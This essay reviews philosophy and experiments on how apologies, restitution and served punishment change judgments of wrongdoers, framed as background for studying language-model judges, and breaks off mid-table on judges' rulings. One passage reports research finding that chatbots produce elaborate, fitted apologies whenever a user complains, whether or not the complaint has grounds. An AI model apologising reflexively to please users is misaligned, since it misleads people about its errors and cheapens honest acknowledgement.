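# How apology, remorse, restitution and served punishment change language models' judgments of wrongdoers

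## Why an apology might change a judgment at all

People who have done wrong often apologise, show regret, return what they took or serve a punishment, and those who judge them are often more lenient as a result. The philosopher Nick Smith (2017), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Apologies and Remorse in Criminal Contexts*, finds this practice throughout criminal justice, from the traffic officer who lets an apologetic speeder off with a warning to the judge in a capital case who decides whether the offender has shown enough remorse to escape execution. Moral philosophers still dispute whether such leniency makes sense, and on what grounds. The question now also arises for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models on vast amounts of human writing, and the models can give an opinion of a wrongdoer to anyone who describes the case and asks.

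Suppose an employee of a small firm claims $1,200 over six months for taxi rides she never took, and the owner finds out. Four things could happen next. She might do nothing. She might write to the owner that she invented the receipts, that this was dishonest and that she is sorry. She might pay the money back without saying anything. Or the owner might suspend her without pay for three months, and she serves the suspension before anyone asks for an opinion of her.

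Her letter is an apology, a statement to the victim or the public that admits a wrong and expresses regret for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists a declared intention not to do such things again. The repayment is restitution, which covers returning, repairing or paying for whatever the wrong damaged. Some studies call it compensation. The suspension is served punishment, a penalty the wrongdoer has already undergone, such as a prison term, a ban or the loss of a job. Remorse, the painful feeling of having done wrong, has no separate version because an observer can only infer it from what she says and does.

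A vignette is a short written case, like this one, whose details a researcher varies one at a time. A model judge is a language model that gives a verdict, rating or score on the person in the vignette. Credit is the fall in blame or punishment, or the rise in trust, when the researcher adds an apology, a sign of remorse, a repayment or a served penalty to an otherwise identical vignette.

An apology can be performative, self-serving or costly. If an employee who has padded her expense claims reads out an apology at a staff meeting, gives up nothing, and goes on padding her claims, the apology is performative. It is self-serving if she writes that the pay is poor, that everybody does it, and that she hopes the owner will remember her apology when he sets the penalty. It is costly if she confesses before any audit and hands over false receipts that nobody would have found. She then gives something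 up, perhaps her job, which makes the apology harder to fake.

### Four questions about one person

"How bad is she?" combines several questions: whether it was wrong to invent the receipts, how blameworthy she is, how much punishment she deserves, and whether the owner can trust her with an expense account now.

A later apology should not change a judge's answer about how wrong the act was. The receipts are still false, and the letter, being a confession, makes the wrong more certain. Pamela Hieronymi (2001) builds a theory of forgiveness around this point in *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness*. She argues that someone who forgives must continue to believe that the act was a serious wrong, that the wrongdoer is a member of the moral community of whom one can expect better, and that the victim ought not to be treated this way. Giving up the first belief excuses the wrongdoer, giving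 up the second means no longer expecting better of her, and giving up the third undervalues the victim. An owner who shrugs off false taxi claims because staff always make them has not forgiven anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes excusing conduct, which implies that the person was not blameworthy for it, from forgiving, which does not. So a judge who rates the fraud itself as less wrong after reading the letter has either made a mistake or answered a different question.

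Blameworthiness is less straightforward because it can mean either how much blame she earned when she filed the receipts or whether people should go on blaming her now. The first depends on what she knew and intended then. Her letter is only evidence of that, and it could even count against her if she admits to planning the scheme for months. An apology can count directly towards the second. A rating scale labelled "blameworthy" does not separate the two, so a drop on it is hard to interpret.

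A victim can also stop blaming a wrongdoer without trusting her again. Hieronymi points out that to accept an apology as sincere, the victim needs to believe only that the wrongdoer does not currently intend to do it again. He can still think that she might someday. The owner could let go of all his anger and still keep her away from the expense forms.

### Withdrawing the insult

Hieronymi offers a reason why the letter might change the owner's anger even though every judgment that justified the anger still stands. She argues that resentment rests on a further judgment. In her view, a past wrong that nobody has marked as wrong amounts to a standing claim that the victim may be treated this way, and resentment is the victim's protest against that claim. The wrongdoer withdraws the claim by renouncing the deed. In Hieronymi's words, "The author has retracted his statement, and anger loses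 its point." She adds that the wrongdoer cannot fully withdraw the claim alone, because the meaning of a deed is partly social and the victim helps settle it.

Adrienne Martin objects that most wrongs carry no such message. Cristina Roadevin sets out this objection and partly accepts it in *An Account of Earned Forgiveness through Apology* (2017). On Martin's view, a wrongdoer insults her victim only if she means him to think that he deserves the treatment, or tacitly believes it herself. The woman with the taxi receipts was probably thinking about her rent. If she made no claim about the owner's worth, she has nothing to retract, yet she plainly owes him an apology.

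Roadevin revises the account by dropping the idea that a wrong sends a message and keeping the idea that it is disrespectful. The employee failed to treat the owner with the respect she owed him, whatever she intended and whether or not he felt belittled, and her apology makes up for that failure. This version seems stronger because it covers both a victim who is too self-assured to feel threatened and a man who never learns that somebody tried to shoot him.

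The two accounts disagree about the employee who repays in silence. Hieronymi holds that restitution and punishment, like apology, can mark a past act as wrong. Roadevin holds that only apology can restore the balance of respect, though a deed counts as an apology if the wrongdoer means it as one. In her example, a conference organiser unfairly doubts a friend's ability and leaves him off the programme, then later invites him to give a plenary talk. The invitation works as an apology if the organiser is owning up to the slight, but not if he merely had a gap to fill. Similarly, a silent bank transfer of 1,200 dollars helps restore the balance of respect only to the extent that the employee means it as an admission of wrongdoing. The employee may owe the money either way, since Roadevin says an apology often leaves compensation or punishment still due.

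Both accounts apply better to the victim than to an outsider. A judge, whether a model or a human, did not suffer the wrong and has no personal resentment to give up. Hieronymi's account partly extends to outsiders, because she thinks an unretracted wrong also threatens the public understanding of right and wrong, in which they have a stake. But concluding that a wrongdoer's suspension should be shorter because she has taken back the insult requires a further argument, which neither philosopher sets out to give.

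### Reducing what is still deserved

The reason to give credit for served punishment is simpler. If 1,200 dollars of false claims deserves three months without pay, and she has already served that, then she deserves no further punishment, and a judge who adds more punishes her twice for the same offense.

One could try to extend this argument to remorse. Guilt hurts, so a remorseful person may already have suffered part of what she deserves. Hieronymi discusses a case from the philosopher David Novitz in which a victim stops being angry because the offender's guilt has satisfied the victim's desire for revenge. Novitz reasonably denies that this is forgiveness, but the offender's suffering might still be a reason to punish less.

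What a wrongdoer deserves depends on the act, which later remorse does not change. Nobody imposed the wrongdoer's feelings of guilt as a penalty, and nobody can measure them. Reducing punishment for those feelings also makes it relatively harsher for people who have nothing to regret. Smith notes that a wrongly convicted defendant who insists on her innocence looks remorseless, and so risks a heavier sentence for a crime she did not commit. He nevertheless thinks that all the major theories of punishment should in principle allow reductions for apology, provided the apology meets a demanding standard. He reports that various sources suggest a reduction of a third, but finds the figure uninformative without details of the offence, the purpose of the punishment and the apology.

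A penalty already served avoids most of these difficulties, at least where it was a penalty for the same wrong. Whether losing a job should count against a court's sentence is more open to dispute. But a served penalty gives little reason to trust the wrongdoer again, because an employee suspended for three months has no expense forms to falsify during that time. Smith makes the same observation about prison, where an offender may meet nothing like the temptation she once gave in to. So a judge with good reasons would give the employee a lot of credit for the served suspension when deciding whether to punish her further, and rather little when deciding whether to trust her. Equal credit on both would suggest that the judge is responding to a general impression of her.

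### Predicting what she will do next

The owner also has a practical interest in her future conduct. In *Experimental evidence that apologies promote forgiveness by communicating relationship value*, Forster, Billingsley and colleagues (2021) give an evolutionary account of forgiveness in which a victim chooses between avoiding the wrongdoer, taking revenge and continuing the relationship. The choice depends mainly on how much the victim is likely to benefit from future dealings with the wrongdoer. A wrong lowers the victim's estimate of that benefit, and an apology raises it again.

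An employer or a court can reason in much the same way about reoffending. The obvious objection is that a wrongdoer who knows that apologies earn leniency will apologise whether or not she has changed. Smith describes apology consultants, and attorneys who charge a thousand dollars an hour, coaching defendants on how and when to express remorse. How much this weakens an apology as evidence of change depends on who apologises, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows.

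Take 100 wrongdoers, of whom 50 have reformed, in the sense that they will not do it again. Suppose 90% of the reformed apologise and 30% of the others do. That gives 45 apologies from the reformed and 15 from the rest, so 45 of the 60 people who apologise have reformed. In the form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

$$P(\text{reformed} \mid \text{apology}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.45}{0.60} = 0.75$$

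Suppose 50 of 100 wrongdoers have reformed, and 90% of the reformed apologise but only 30% of the unreformed do. An apology then raises the probability of reform from 50% to 75%. If 90% of the unreformed apologise too, there are 45 apologies from each group, and the probability stays at 50%. Economists call a message that takes no effort or sacrifice to send "cheap talk". Here everyone has the same reason to send it, so the judge learns nothing from it. The change in probability depends on the ratio between the two groups' rates of apology, which is three to one in the first case and one to one in the second, even if the wording is equally moving in both.

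The absence of an apology is also evidence. With the original rates, 5 reformed and 35 unreformed people say nothing, so a wrongdoer who stays silent has only a 12.5% chance of having reformed. The measured credit for an apology therefore depends on what it is compared with. A perfectly rational judge's estimates of the chance of reform should differ by 62.5 percentage points if the comparison vignette states that the wrongdoer never apologised, but by only 25 points if it leaves the subject out. The credit also depends on the starting estimate. If the judge already thinks someone is 90% likely to have reformed, the same apology adds only about six points. Forster and colleagues found something similar in people, whose forgiveness depended less on an apology when it came from someone they already valued.

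An apology that is hard to make can help a judge tell the reformed from the unreformed, but only if it is harder for the unreformed to make. Suppose there are 50 people in each group, and 40% of the reformed would confess before an audit but only 4% of the unreformed would. Then 20 reformed people and 2 unreformed people would confess, so a judge who sees such a confession can be about 91% confident of reform. Similarly, an offer to have every future receipt checked is a small burden for an employee who means to file honest claims and a large one for an employee who does not. Money is a poorer test. Smith remarks that a small sum an indigent prisoner has worked hard to earn can reveal more contrition than a large cheque from a rich and unmoved offender.

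Leniency for apologies can make them weaker evidence of reform if wrongdoers know about it. An unreformed wrongdoer will apologise whenever she expects the leniency to outweigh the drawbacks of apologising. If the leniency is great enough, everyone will apologise, and the judge's estimate returns to 50%. *Just Apologies* (Smith, 2013) describes how the law can both deter and reward apologies: a full apology admits guilt and can destroy a defendant's case, while a well-timed and carefully worded one can take years off a sentence.

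### What a full apology contains

Smith's own remedy for coached contrition is to ask for much more than the word "sorry". He calls the fullest kind of apology categorical, and his 2017 guidelines for courts break it into thirteen elements. For the taxi receipts they come to this:

1. She sets out in detail what she did.
2. She accepts blame, which is more than voicing sympathy or "taking responsibility".
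3. She has the standing to do so, as the culprit; her lawyer or her mother could not do it for her.
4. She names each harm separately and does not hide a large one behind a small one.
5. She identifies the principle that each harm violated.
6. She holds that principle herself.
7. She treats the owner as someone entitled to question and judge her.
8. She regrets the act and wishes it undone, which differs from regretting that he caught her.
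9. She delivers the apology to him.
10. She reforms, and keeps it up for life.
11. She makes proportionate redress.
12. She intends the apology for his good and does not offer it mainly to help herself.
13. She feels fitting sorrow, guilt and sympathy.

Smith's 2008 book lists twelve features of an apology, one of which is reform and redress. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this account the strictest of its kind. Few real apologies would have all twelve features, and Smith does not require them to. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) explains that he offers the list as a benchmark for actual apologies, so an apology that lacks some of the features can still be genuine and significant. The opposite extreme, according to the paper, is the rote apology, such as a recorded message that apologizes for the delay while a caller waits for the bank.

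Some elements of an apology are much easier to check than others. A reader can see from the text whether the apology gives detail, accepts blame, and names the harms and principles involved. Reform and redress can be checked only against a record of conduct, and reform takes years. Nobody can observe intentions and feelings. Smith would have reviewers infer them from a pattern of behaviour and give little weight to tears or repeated "very"s. A model judging a vignette has only the words of the apology and the facts the researcher chose to include.

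Those words have become easy to produce. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, studied how users respond when a chatbot apologises for its own errors, using apologies they wrote from Smith's list. An "empathic" version emphasised regret, guilt and sympathy, and an "explanatory" one emphasised the facts and the causes. Magnus and colleagues observe that chatbots produce elaborate apologies fitted to the occasion, and tend to do so whenever a user complains, with or without grounds. They argue that if a person apologised like that, the apologies would carry no real weight, which is the one-to-one case in the calculation above. An employee facing a disciplinary hearing can ask the same chatbot for a draft. The draft may well include the elements that a reader can check on the page, but it will be no evidence that she has changed. The chatbot cannot change when she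 confessed or whether she made repayment before anyone asked.

A reviewer who rewards polish can also miss remorse that is there. Smith cites a criminal case, *People v. McDade*, in which the defendant told the court that he regretted the situation he had got into and wanted to return to his family. The appellate court concluded that he was sorry for what he had done to himself and not for what he had done to the victim. The court may have been right, but Smith warns that inarticulate defendants are especially prone to speak of regret in this loose way.

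## Experiments on people: which apologies and repairs reduce blame

Psychologists usually measure how much an apology helps by asking people how far they forgive the offender. In *The Road to Forgiveness* (2010), Fehr, Gelfand and Nag combined 175 studies of one victim forgiving one offender, with 26,006 participants in total. The correlation between receiving an apology and forgiving was .40, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For example, if 100 of 200 victims received an apology and 100 of the 200 forgave, a correlation of .40 would mean that 70 of the victims who received an apology forgave, compared with 30 of those who did not.

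Hornsey, Schumann and colleagues, in *Conservatives are more reluctant to give and receive apologies than liberals*, compare this figure with others from the same analysis. Forgiveness had a correlation of .50 with whether the offender meant to do it, .34 with the victim's general readiness to forgive, and −.26 with the severity of the harm. So apologies seem to matter more than the severity of the harm and somewhat less than intent. But these are correlations, and outside the laboratory, people who apologise may also have done less harm or have closer ties to the victim.

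Hornsey and colleagues also surveyed 2,130 adults in nine countries. Participants rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, whether three offenders should be forgiven: a colleague who loses his temper at them in public, an acquaintance who criticises them behind their back, and a partner who sleeps with someone else. The average was 35.0 if the offender did not apologise and 57.2 if he apologised and seemed genuinely sorry, a gap of nearly one standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread). This gap probably overstates the effect of an apology alone, because everyone answered both versions of each question and could see what the researchers were comparing, and because the apology version described the offender as seeming sincere.

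People also differed in how much credit they gave, so a human benchmark is an average over people who disagree. More conservative participants gave slightly less credit (a correlation of −.17), as did those more comfortable with some groups dominating others (−.26).

### Saying sorry and giving it back

Witvliet, Root Luna and colleagues (2020), in *Apology and Restitution*, separated the effects of apology and restitution by asking 61 American students to imagine a burglary. The burglar takes $50, some credit cards, a watch and a keepsake from a loved one, and the police catch nobody. Each student then imagined four sequels. In one, the burglar sends an anonymous letter that says the break-in was wrong, describes a guilty conscience and promises never to do it again. In another, a parcel returns the wallet and the watch, with $60 and a one-line note saying the money is for the trouble. In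 a third, the parcel comes with the full apology. In the last, nothing arrives and the student spends a day replacing cards.

*Walk the Talk* (Szanton, Kodipady and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar question with onlookers. In each of three studies, 100 American adults read 16 vignettes, each about a powerful person doing something prejudiced. In one vignette, a famous musician underpays the only technician of colour on her staff. Depending on the version, she then carries on planning her tour, apologises to him, corrects his pay and gives him a bonus for the lost wages, or both apologises and makes those payments. Participants answered several questions about what she did, each on a scale from 0 to 6.

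| Study | Average rating (range of scale) | Neither | Apology only | Restitution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witvliet and colleagues | Unforgiveness (12–60) | 40.0 | 33.1 | 28.1 | 24.5 |
| Witvliet and colleagues | Forgiveness (6–30) | 10.7 | 14.0 | 16.7 | 19.7 |
| Witvliet and colleagues | Anger (0–20) | 16.2 | 12.8 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Szanton and colleagues, Study 1 | Quality of the response (0–6) | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
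| Szanton and colleagues, Study 2 | Intent behind the response (0–6) | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Szanton and colleagues, Study 2 | Impact of the response (0–6) | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

Apology helped on all of these measures, and restitution helped more on most of them. Witvliet and colleagues report effect sizes as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains once variation due to the other factors is set aside. For anger, it was .70 for restitution and .30 for apology. For forgiveness, it was .69 and .57. Restitution and apology increased empathy with the burglar about equally. Szanton and colleagues use Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. In their first study, d was 0.97 for restitution and 0.65 for apology.

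However, restitution's lead over apology depends partly on what the researchers asked. A student who gets her wallet back has lost less, so she has less to be angry about, whatever she thinks of the burglar. In the prejudice studies, "impact" combined three questions: whether the response was effective, whether it would make a difference, and whether it cost money. A bonus scores well on these almost by definition. "Intent" combined questions about whether the response was sincere, genuine, remorseful and morally good. On intent, the two scored close together, with restitution ahead by 0.70 to 0.63 in Study 2 and apology ahead by 0.80 to 0.69 in Study 3. People seem to learn about as much from an apology as from restitution about whether a wrongdoer is sorry.

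When a wrongdoer both apologizes and makes restitution, the second gesture usually adds less than the first. In the first prejudice study, an apology raised the rated quality of the response by 1.3 points when the wrongdoer did nothing else, but by only 0.4 when she also paid. In Study 2, adding an apology to restitution raised the rated impact by 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. It did add something in Study 3, so it is safer to conclude that the apology adds little than that it adds nothing. In the burglary study, each gesture increased forgiveness and empathy by about as much with the other as without it.

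Restitution does not always work better than an apology. Witvliet and colleagues describe a laboratory study by Carlisle and others in which somebody shared out raffle tickets unfairly. Victims who received an apology note reported more forgiveness, while victims who received restitution gave more tickets back when their turn came. The same gesture may therefore affect what people report and how they act differently. *Neural Correlates of Receiving an Apology and Active Forgiveness* (Strang, Utikal and colleagues, 2014) cites in its introduction a field experiment by Abeler and colleagues, in which customers of an online shop forgave nearly twice as often after an apology as after a payment. However, a shop's small payment to an annoyed customer may mean something quite different from a burglar returning a wallet.

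Witvliet and colleagues also recorded the students' heart rate and blood pressure while they imagined each sequel. The apology had small effects, lowering heart rate (eta-squared = .08) and a measure of cardiac strain (.09), but restitution had no measurable effect on either. They suggest that the apology may have signalled empathy and support for the victim in a way that money did not, which is plausible but untested. A language model has no equivalent physical response, so only the students' ratings can serve as a benchmark for it.

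### Whether the act itself looks less bad

Szanton and colleagues also asked participants to rate how severe and how intentional the harm was. Restitution slightly lowered these ratings, even though it came after the act, by 0.16 points in Study 1, 0.28 in Study 2 and 0.14 in Study 3. An apology lowered them only in Study 2, by 0.18 points. In Study 1, the effect of restitution remained when the researchers controlled for how bad each participant had thought the harm was before reading the response.

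Part of this shift could be reasonable, because a technician who gets his lost wages back has suffered a smaller loss, and a participant might rate it as less severe. That would not explain a change in how intentional the underpayment looks, but the researchers averaged the two questions, so it is hard to know which rating changed. The shift is small next to the gains of one or two points in ratings of the response. People mostly judge the act separately from what the wrongdoer does afterward, though the response slightly affects how they judge the act.

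Friendship had a larger unintended effect. In Study 3, half of the vignettes made the wrongdoer a close friend of the victim. In those vignettes, participants rated the same sort of harm 0.26 points lower and the wrongdoer's intentions in responding 0.40 points higher.

### Which parts of an apology count

*An Exploration of the Structure of Effective Apologies* (Lewicki, Polin and Lount, 2016) tested six components of an apology: an expression of regret, an explanation of what went wrong, an acknowledgement of responsibility, a declaration of repentance, an offer of repair and a request for forgiveness. Participants judged them singly and in combination, both as definitions and as part of a story about a breach of trust. Apologies with more components worked better. According to a practitioner's summary, Tammy Lenski's *The key ingredients of an effective apology*, acknowledging responsibility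 mattered most, followed by offering repair, and then by regret, explanation and repentance about equally. A request for forgiveness mattered least, and the researchers thought a wrongdoer could leave it out.

This ranking fits the demanding philosophical standard fairly well, since Smith also asks for acceptance of blame and for redress. Lewicki's explanation, which Lenski quotes, is that someone who offers to fix the damage commits himself to action rather than only talking. But the participants only read statements, so the offer they judged was still just a promise. Jeter and Brannon, cited by Szanton and colleagues, similarly found that a promise to "make it up" to the victim predicted forgiving behaviour better than six other responses, including "I feel bad" and "I was wrong". If promises of repair earn credit before anyone has repaired anything, a wrongdoer can get some of the credit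 for restitution by adding one sentence.

### Apologies with a motive

The experiment by Strang and colleagues comes close to a test of self-serving apologies, although they designed it to study what happens in the brain when someone receives an apology. One group of 38 people answered multiple-choice questions. A right answer earned the player and a partner 100 points each. A wrong answer left the partner with 50 and the player with at least 110, so players gained by getting questions wrong. They answered only 46% correctly, while people in a pilot run who were paid for every right answer got 87%. Some of the wrong answers were evidently deliberate, although the partner could not tell which.

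After a wrong answer, the player could send a message. The partner, one of 32 people who were each lying in a scanner, then chose whether to forgive. Forgiving took nothing from the partner and raised the player's total from 110 points to 140. Each partner saw 45 wrong answers with an apology and 45 without. On average, they forgave 26.4 of those with an apology (about 59%) and 11.5 of those without (about 25%).

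Every apologising player stood to gain 30 points from forgiveness, and the partners knew the rules. The partners did not read the messages as they came in. They looked at six sample apologies before the experiment began, and after that saw only a notice that the player had apologised. So the bare fact of an apology, from someone with an obvious financial motive, more than doubled the rate of forgiveness. The experiment cannot show how much this motive weakened the effect of apologising, because everyone who apologised had it. The forgivers also had no reason to be careful with the points, since the experimenters provided them.

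Beyens, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *The strength of a remorseful heart*, also object to this design because people who have to answer "do you forgive?" after every apology may say yes out of politeness. They measured retaliation instead. In their first experiment, 36 students in Beijing played a reaction-time game against two supposed opponents, who chose painful electric shocks for them and picked the stronger setting three times out of four. During a break, one opponent sent a note apologising for the strong shocks and promising to change. After the break, the students chose the shocks, and they gave milder ones to the opponent who had apologised. The students knew from the start that the roles would change, but they believed that neither opponent knew, so the apology did not look like an attempt to escape revenge.

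The comparison may overstate the apology's effect, though. The other opponent's note said that the game was exciting and that the shocks probably did not hurt much, which sounds like a taunt, so some of the difference may be a penalty for taunting.

Further evidence on insincere apologies comes from studies that other researchers describe in passing:

- Witvliet and colleagues report an experiment in which somebody harassed participants during mental arithmetic and then gave a good apology, an apology without remorse, or none. Five minutes later, among the most hostile participants, blood pressure had recovered best after the good apology, moderately after the remorseless one and poorly after none. By ten minutes those who received no apology still had higher blood pressure than those who received either kind.
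- Szanton and colleagues cite a study by Skarlicki and others in which a player in an economic game sent an apologetic message along with an unfair offer. The message could provoke retaliation.
- They also cite work by Okimoto and others, who reminded participants how common public apologies have become. Those participants were more likely to expect an apology and less likely to find one satisfying.

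People seem to give partial credit for an apology that lacks feeling, while an apology that comes with a fresh wrong can do harm. That makes sense if people look for contradictions between words and conduct and give the benefit of the doubt when they find none. None of these studies covers plainly coerced apologies, such as one a manager reads out because the company ordered him to. The nearest case is Okimoto's, in which custom demanded the apology and people discounted it.

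### Deliberate wrongs

Researchers often report that apologies backfire when the offence was intentional. Strang and colleagues, citing earlier work, make this point about economic games. *When Saying Sorry May Not Help* (Freedman, Burgoon and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with someone who spills a drink on you on purpose and then says sorry.

Apologies can help even when the wrong was deliberate. Burglary is deliberate, yet the burglar's letter reduced anger and raised forgiveness. The opponents in Beijing appeared to choose strong shocks, and the apology still helped. The nine-country survey also included deliberate wrongs such as infidelity and malicious gossip.

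There is better evidence for a weaker claim, that an apology helps less when the wrong was deliberate. Lewicki and colleagues gave participants a story about a job applicant who had filed an incorrect tax return, and half of them learned that he had done it knowingly. According to *The six elements of an effective apology, according to science* (2016), a news release on the study, these participants were less likely to accept his apology than those who attributed the error to incompetence. The relative value of the six components of an apology stayed the same. Deliberateness alone may not be enough to make an apology backfire.

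Freedman and colleagues studied social rejections, in which one person turns down another's request for company. In their first set of experiments, 1,096 people wrote what they thought was a good way of saying no to a colleague, a date, an acquaintance or a roommate, and 39% of them included an apology. Independent raters expected the refusals with apologies to hurt more (d = 0.35). The writers chose whether to apologise, so those refusals may have differed in other ways as well.

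The next experiments avoided that problem. A student met a stranger, actually an actor working for the researchers, who chatted pleasantly and then refused to work with the student on a task. Half of the time, the actor also said "I'm sorry". The student later decided how much hot sauce the actor would eat, knowing that the actor disliked spicy food. In the first run, with 135 students, they poured 5.8 grams after an apology and 3.2 grams without one. In a repeat with 236 students, the amounts were 9.1 and 5.8 grams, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Across the two runs combined, apologising had a small effect (d = 0.27), with students pouring more hot sauce for actors who apologised.

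In a final study, 426 people watched a filmed rejection between roommates and predicted how the rejected roommate would react. On a seven-point scale, they expected the roommate to feel more compelled to express forgiveness after an apology than without one (4.27 against 3.53, d = 0.41), but not to actually forgive more (3.42 against 3.40). They also rated the rejection with the apology as less sincere.

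Freedman and colleagues suggest that people see a rejection as intentional. Hieronymi's account, on which an apology works by renouncing the deed, fits their results and the burglary study equally well. The burglar wishes he had never broken in, whereas someone who says "I'm sorry" while refusing another person's company renounces nothing, and neither does a player who apologises while making an unfair offer. It is also doubtful that declining somebody's company is a wrong, so the rejection results apply only loosely to judgments of wrongdoers.

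### Why victims respond

Forster and colleagues proposed that an apology raises the wrongdoer's value as a partner, and tested this on 971 American workers recruited online. Each participant spent nearly ten minutes exchanging personal details with another, which made the two feel noticeably closer. Each then wrote a short essay on a cause that mattered to them and received an insulting comment on it, which appeared to come from either the person they had just got to know or a stranger. The insulter then sent either an apology with a dollar or a neutral remark about the task.

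The apology raised both the insulter's perceived value and the victim's forgiveness. It raised forgiveness less than half as much when it came from the person the victim already knew (0.12 against 0.28 on the study's scale). Forster and colleagues take this as evidence for their mechanism, because if getting to know someone and hearing their apology both work by raising that person's perceived value, an apology should add less when the victim already knows the person. In their statistical model, the rise in perceived value accounted for all of the apology's benefit. With perceived value held constant, the apology slightly reduced forgiveness (−0.09).

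The experiment is better than most, because the researchers randomly assigned both the apology and the acquaintance. Still, victims may simply hold less against someone they like, and so have less to forgive. The dollar is a more serious problem, because the experiment cannot separate the effect of the words from the effect of the payment. Of the 971 participants, 467 gave signs of suspecting the set-up, though their answers did not differ significantly from the others'.

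It is also unclear how far the result about acquaintances extends. In Szanton and colleagues' third study, onlookers gave about the same credit for an apology between friends as between strangers. Forster and colleagues themselves mention survey research in which apologies worked better in long and close relationships.

### Real victims, imagined victims and onlookers

Most of these experiments use imagined wrongs, and people are poor at predicting how they would react to real ones. Scientific American's *Apologies Fail to Live Up to Our Expectations* describes a test of this by David De Cremer and colleagues. Participants could give €10 to a partner. The researchers tripled the money, but the partner returned only €5. Some participants then received a written apology, some imagined receiving one, and some imagined the whole episode. Those who imagined the apology rated it as more valuable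 and more reconciling than those who received one did, even when both groups had actually lost the money.

The participants then played again with the same partner and chose how much of another €10 to hand over. Those who imagined everything predicted that they would send €5.20. Those who had really lost money and received an apology sent €3.31. The article gives no figure for people who got no apology, so the €3.31 does not show whether the apology restored any trust. The gap may also be partly because those who imagined the betrayal underestimated how much it would hurt. Still, since the real victims sent less than the others predicted, vignette studies probably overstate what an apology does for a real victim.

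Onlookers differ from victims in other ways. Witvliet and colleagues describe a role-play in which groups of four acted out a meeting between a young offender, his victim and their two mothers. The researchers told some offenders to apologise and offer restitution and forbade others to do so. The victim and the victim's mother generally forgave more after an apology with restitution. The offender's mother forgave less often than the other two, and equally often with or without the apology and restitution.

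A model judging a vignette is an onlooker to an imagined wrong, so its ratings should be compared with those of people who read vignettes, not with the amounts that real victims send in a trust game. The measured effect of an apology also depends on what happens in the comparison case. In the nine-country survey, the comparison vignette stated that the offender did not apologise, and in the prejudice studies the musician ignored the technician. An apology should therefore earn less credit than these studies report when the comparison vignette simply doesn't mention one.

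### Offenders who have already suffered

There is much less experimental evidence on served punishment. Hornsey and colleagues summarise a psychological account in which remorse is a form of suffering that restores some of the balance the wrong upset, so people see less need to punish the offender further. A prison term or the loss of a job should have the same effect, and more reliably, because remorse is easier to fake, but their survey did not test this.

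In an earlier study by Witvliet and others, 56 participants imagined being the victim of a crime with different outcomes while the researchers measured their heart rate and blood pressure. Cardiac strain rose when there was neither justice nor forgiveness. It was lower when the offender was punished, but not reliably lower when he showed remorse and made restitution. So punishing an offender may calm his victim. Neither study tested whether a calmer victim, or an onlooker who knows about the punishment, would then choose a lighter further penalty.

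### What to expect of a human-like judge

These experiments support several predictions about a model judge whose verdicts resemble those of ordinary people. The experiments describe how people respond, which sometimes differs from how they should. The list excludes served punishment because the evidence on it is too weak to support a prediction.

1. An apology clearly raises forgiveness but leaves it far from complete. When the comparison is an offender who refuses to apologise, the gain is around 20 points on a 100-point scale.
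2. Restitution earns more credit than an apology when the question is how good the wrongdoer's response was, and about the same when the question is whether she is sorry.
3. An apology on top of restitution adds less to the rating of the response than an apology alone.
4. Ratings of how bad the act was barely change after an apology. They may fall slightly after restitution.
5. An apology that accepts responsibility and offers repair does better than one that mainly asks for forgiveness.
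6. The same apology earns less after a deliberate wrong than after an incompetent one.
7. A visible motive for apologising does not cancel the credit, but continuing the wrong while apologising does, and can make matters worse.

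## Field evidence on people: courts, parole boards and employers

Most participants in those experiments encountered a single apology, whereas a sentencing judge may hear several in a morning, often from defendants who have a lawyer beside them and stand to gain a lighter sentence. Courts also have rules about when remorse may count, so the timing of an apology can matter as much as its wording.

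### Before and after the verdict

Suppose the owner reports the false taxi claims to the police and the employee denies them. Her letter is evidence against her, because in it she admits inventing the receipts. After a conviction or guilty plea, nobody has to prove her guilt, and the same letter can persuade the court to punish her less. *Contrition in the Courtroom* (Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich, 2013) explains that many lawyers therefore tell clients not to apologise until a court has settled who is liable. It also describes experiments in which mock jurors tended to recommend shorter sentences for remorseful defendants but sometimes convicted them more often.

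Zhong's *Judging Remorse* reports a complaint by the law professor Bryan Ward that courts treat silence, or a claim of innocence, as a lack of remorse, even though the US Constitution protects defendants from having to incriminate themselves. Defendants who plan to appeal still face this problem at sentencing, since an apology there can damage the appeal.

In England and Wales, the Sentencing Council (2019) tells courts that they may reduce a sentence for genuine remorse but should never increase one for a lack of it. This reduction is separate from the one for pleading guilty, and just claiming remorse may not be enough to earn it. The rule only partly protects a defendant who stays silent, because he will still serve longer than those who get the reduction.

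American federal courts reward "acceptance of responsibility", which is easier to check than remorse. Each offence has a level, which together with the defendant's criminal record sets a recommended prison range. A judge can lower the level by two for a defendant who clearly accepts responsibility. For someone at level 12 with little or no record, the range falls from 10–16 months to 6–12. According to the official commentary, quoted in an appeals court ruling published by FindLaw, the reduction is not meant for a defendant who denies guilt at trial, is convicted, and only then admits guilt and expresses remorse.

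Most federal defendants get this reduction. In fiscal 2025, it was given in about 93% of robbery cases and 73% of murder cases, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission. Almost 95% of American criminal cases end in a guilty plea (Shostak and Guffey, 2018), so the reduction mostly reflects guilty pleas and is weak evidence of remorse.

### Six experiments with working judges

Rachlinski and colleagues gave written cases to 996 judges at training conferences. They randomly assigned each judge to read one version of a case, with or without an apology, and did not tell the judges beforehand that the research was about apologies.

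| Case | Judges who answered | Average decision | No apology | Apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury from a faulty handsaw | 122 | Fair settlement | $343,400 | $474,100 |
| Chair knocked away at a barbecue | 85 | Fair settlement | $247,700 | $230,900 |
| Credit card debt from a holiday | 111 | Reluctance to cancel the debt (1–6) | 4.50 | 4.46 |
| Speeding in a work zone | 102 | Fine | $173 | $246 |
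| Threat to kill a judge | 310 | Prison sentence | 1.92 years | 1.53 years |
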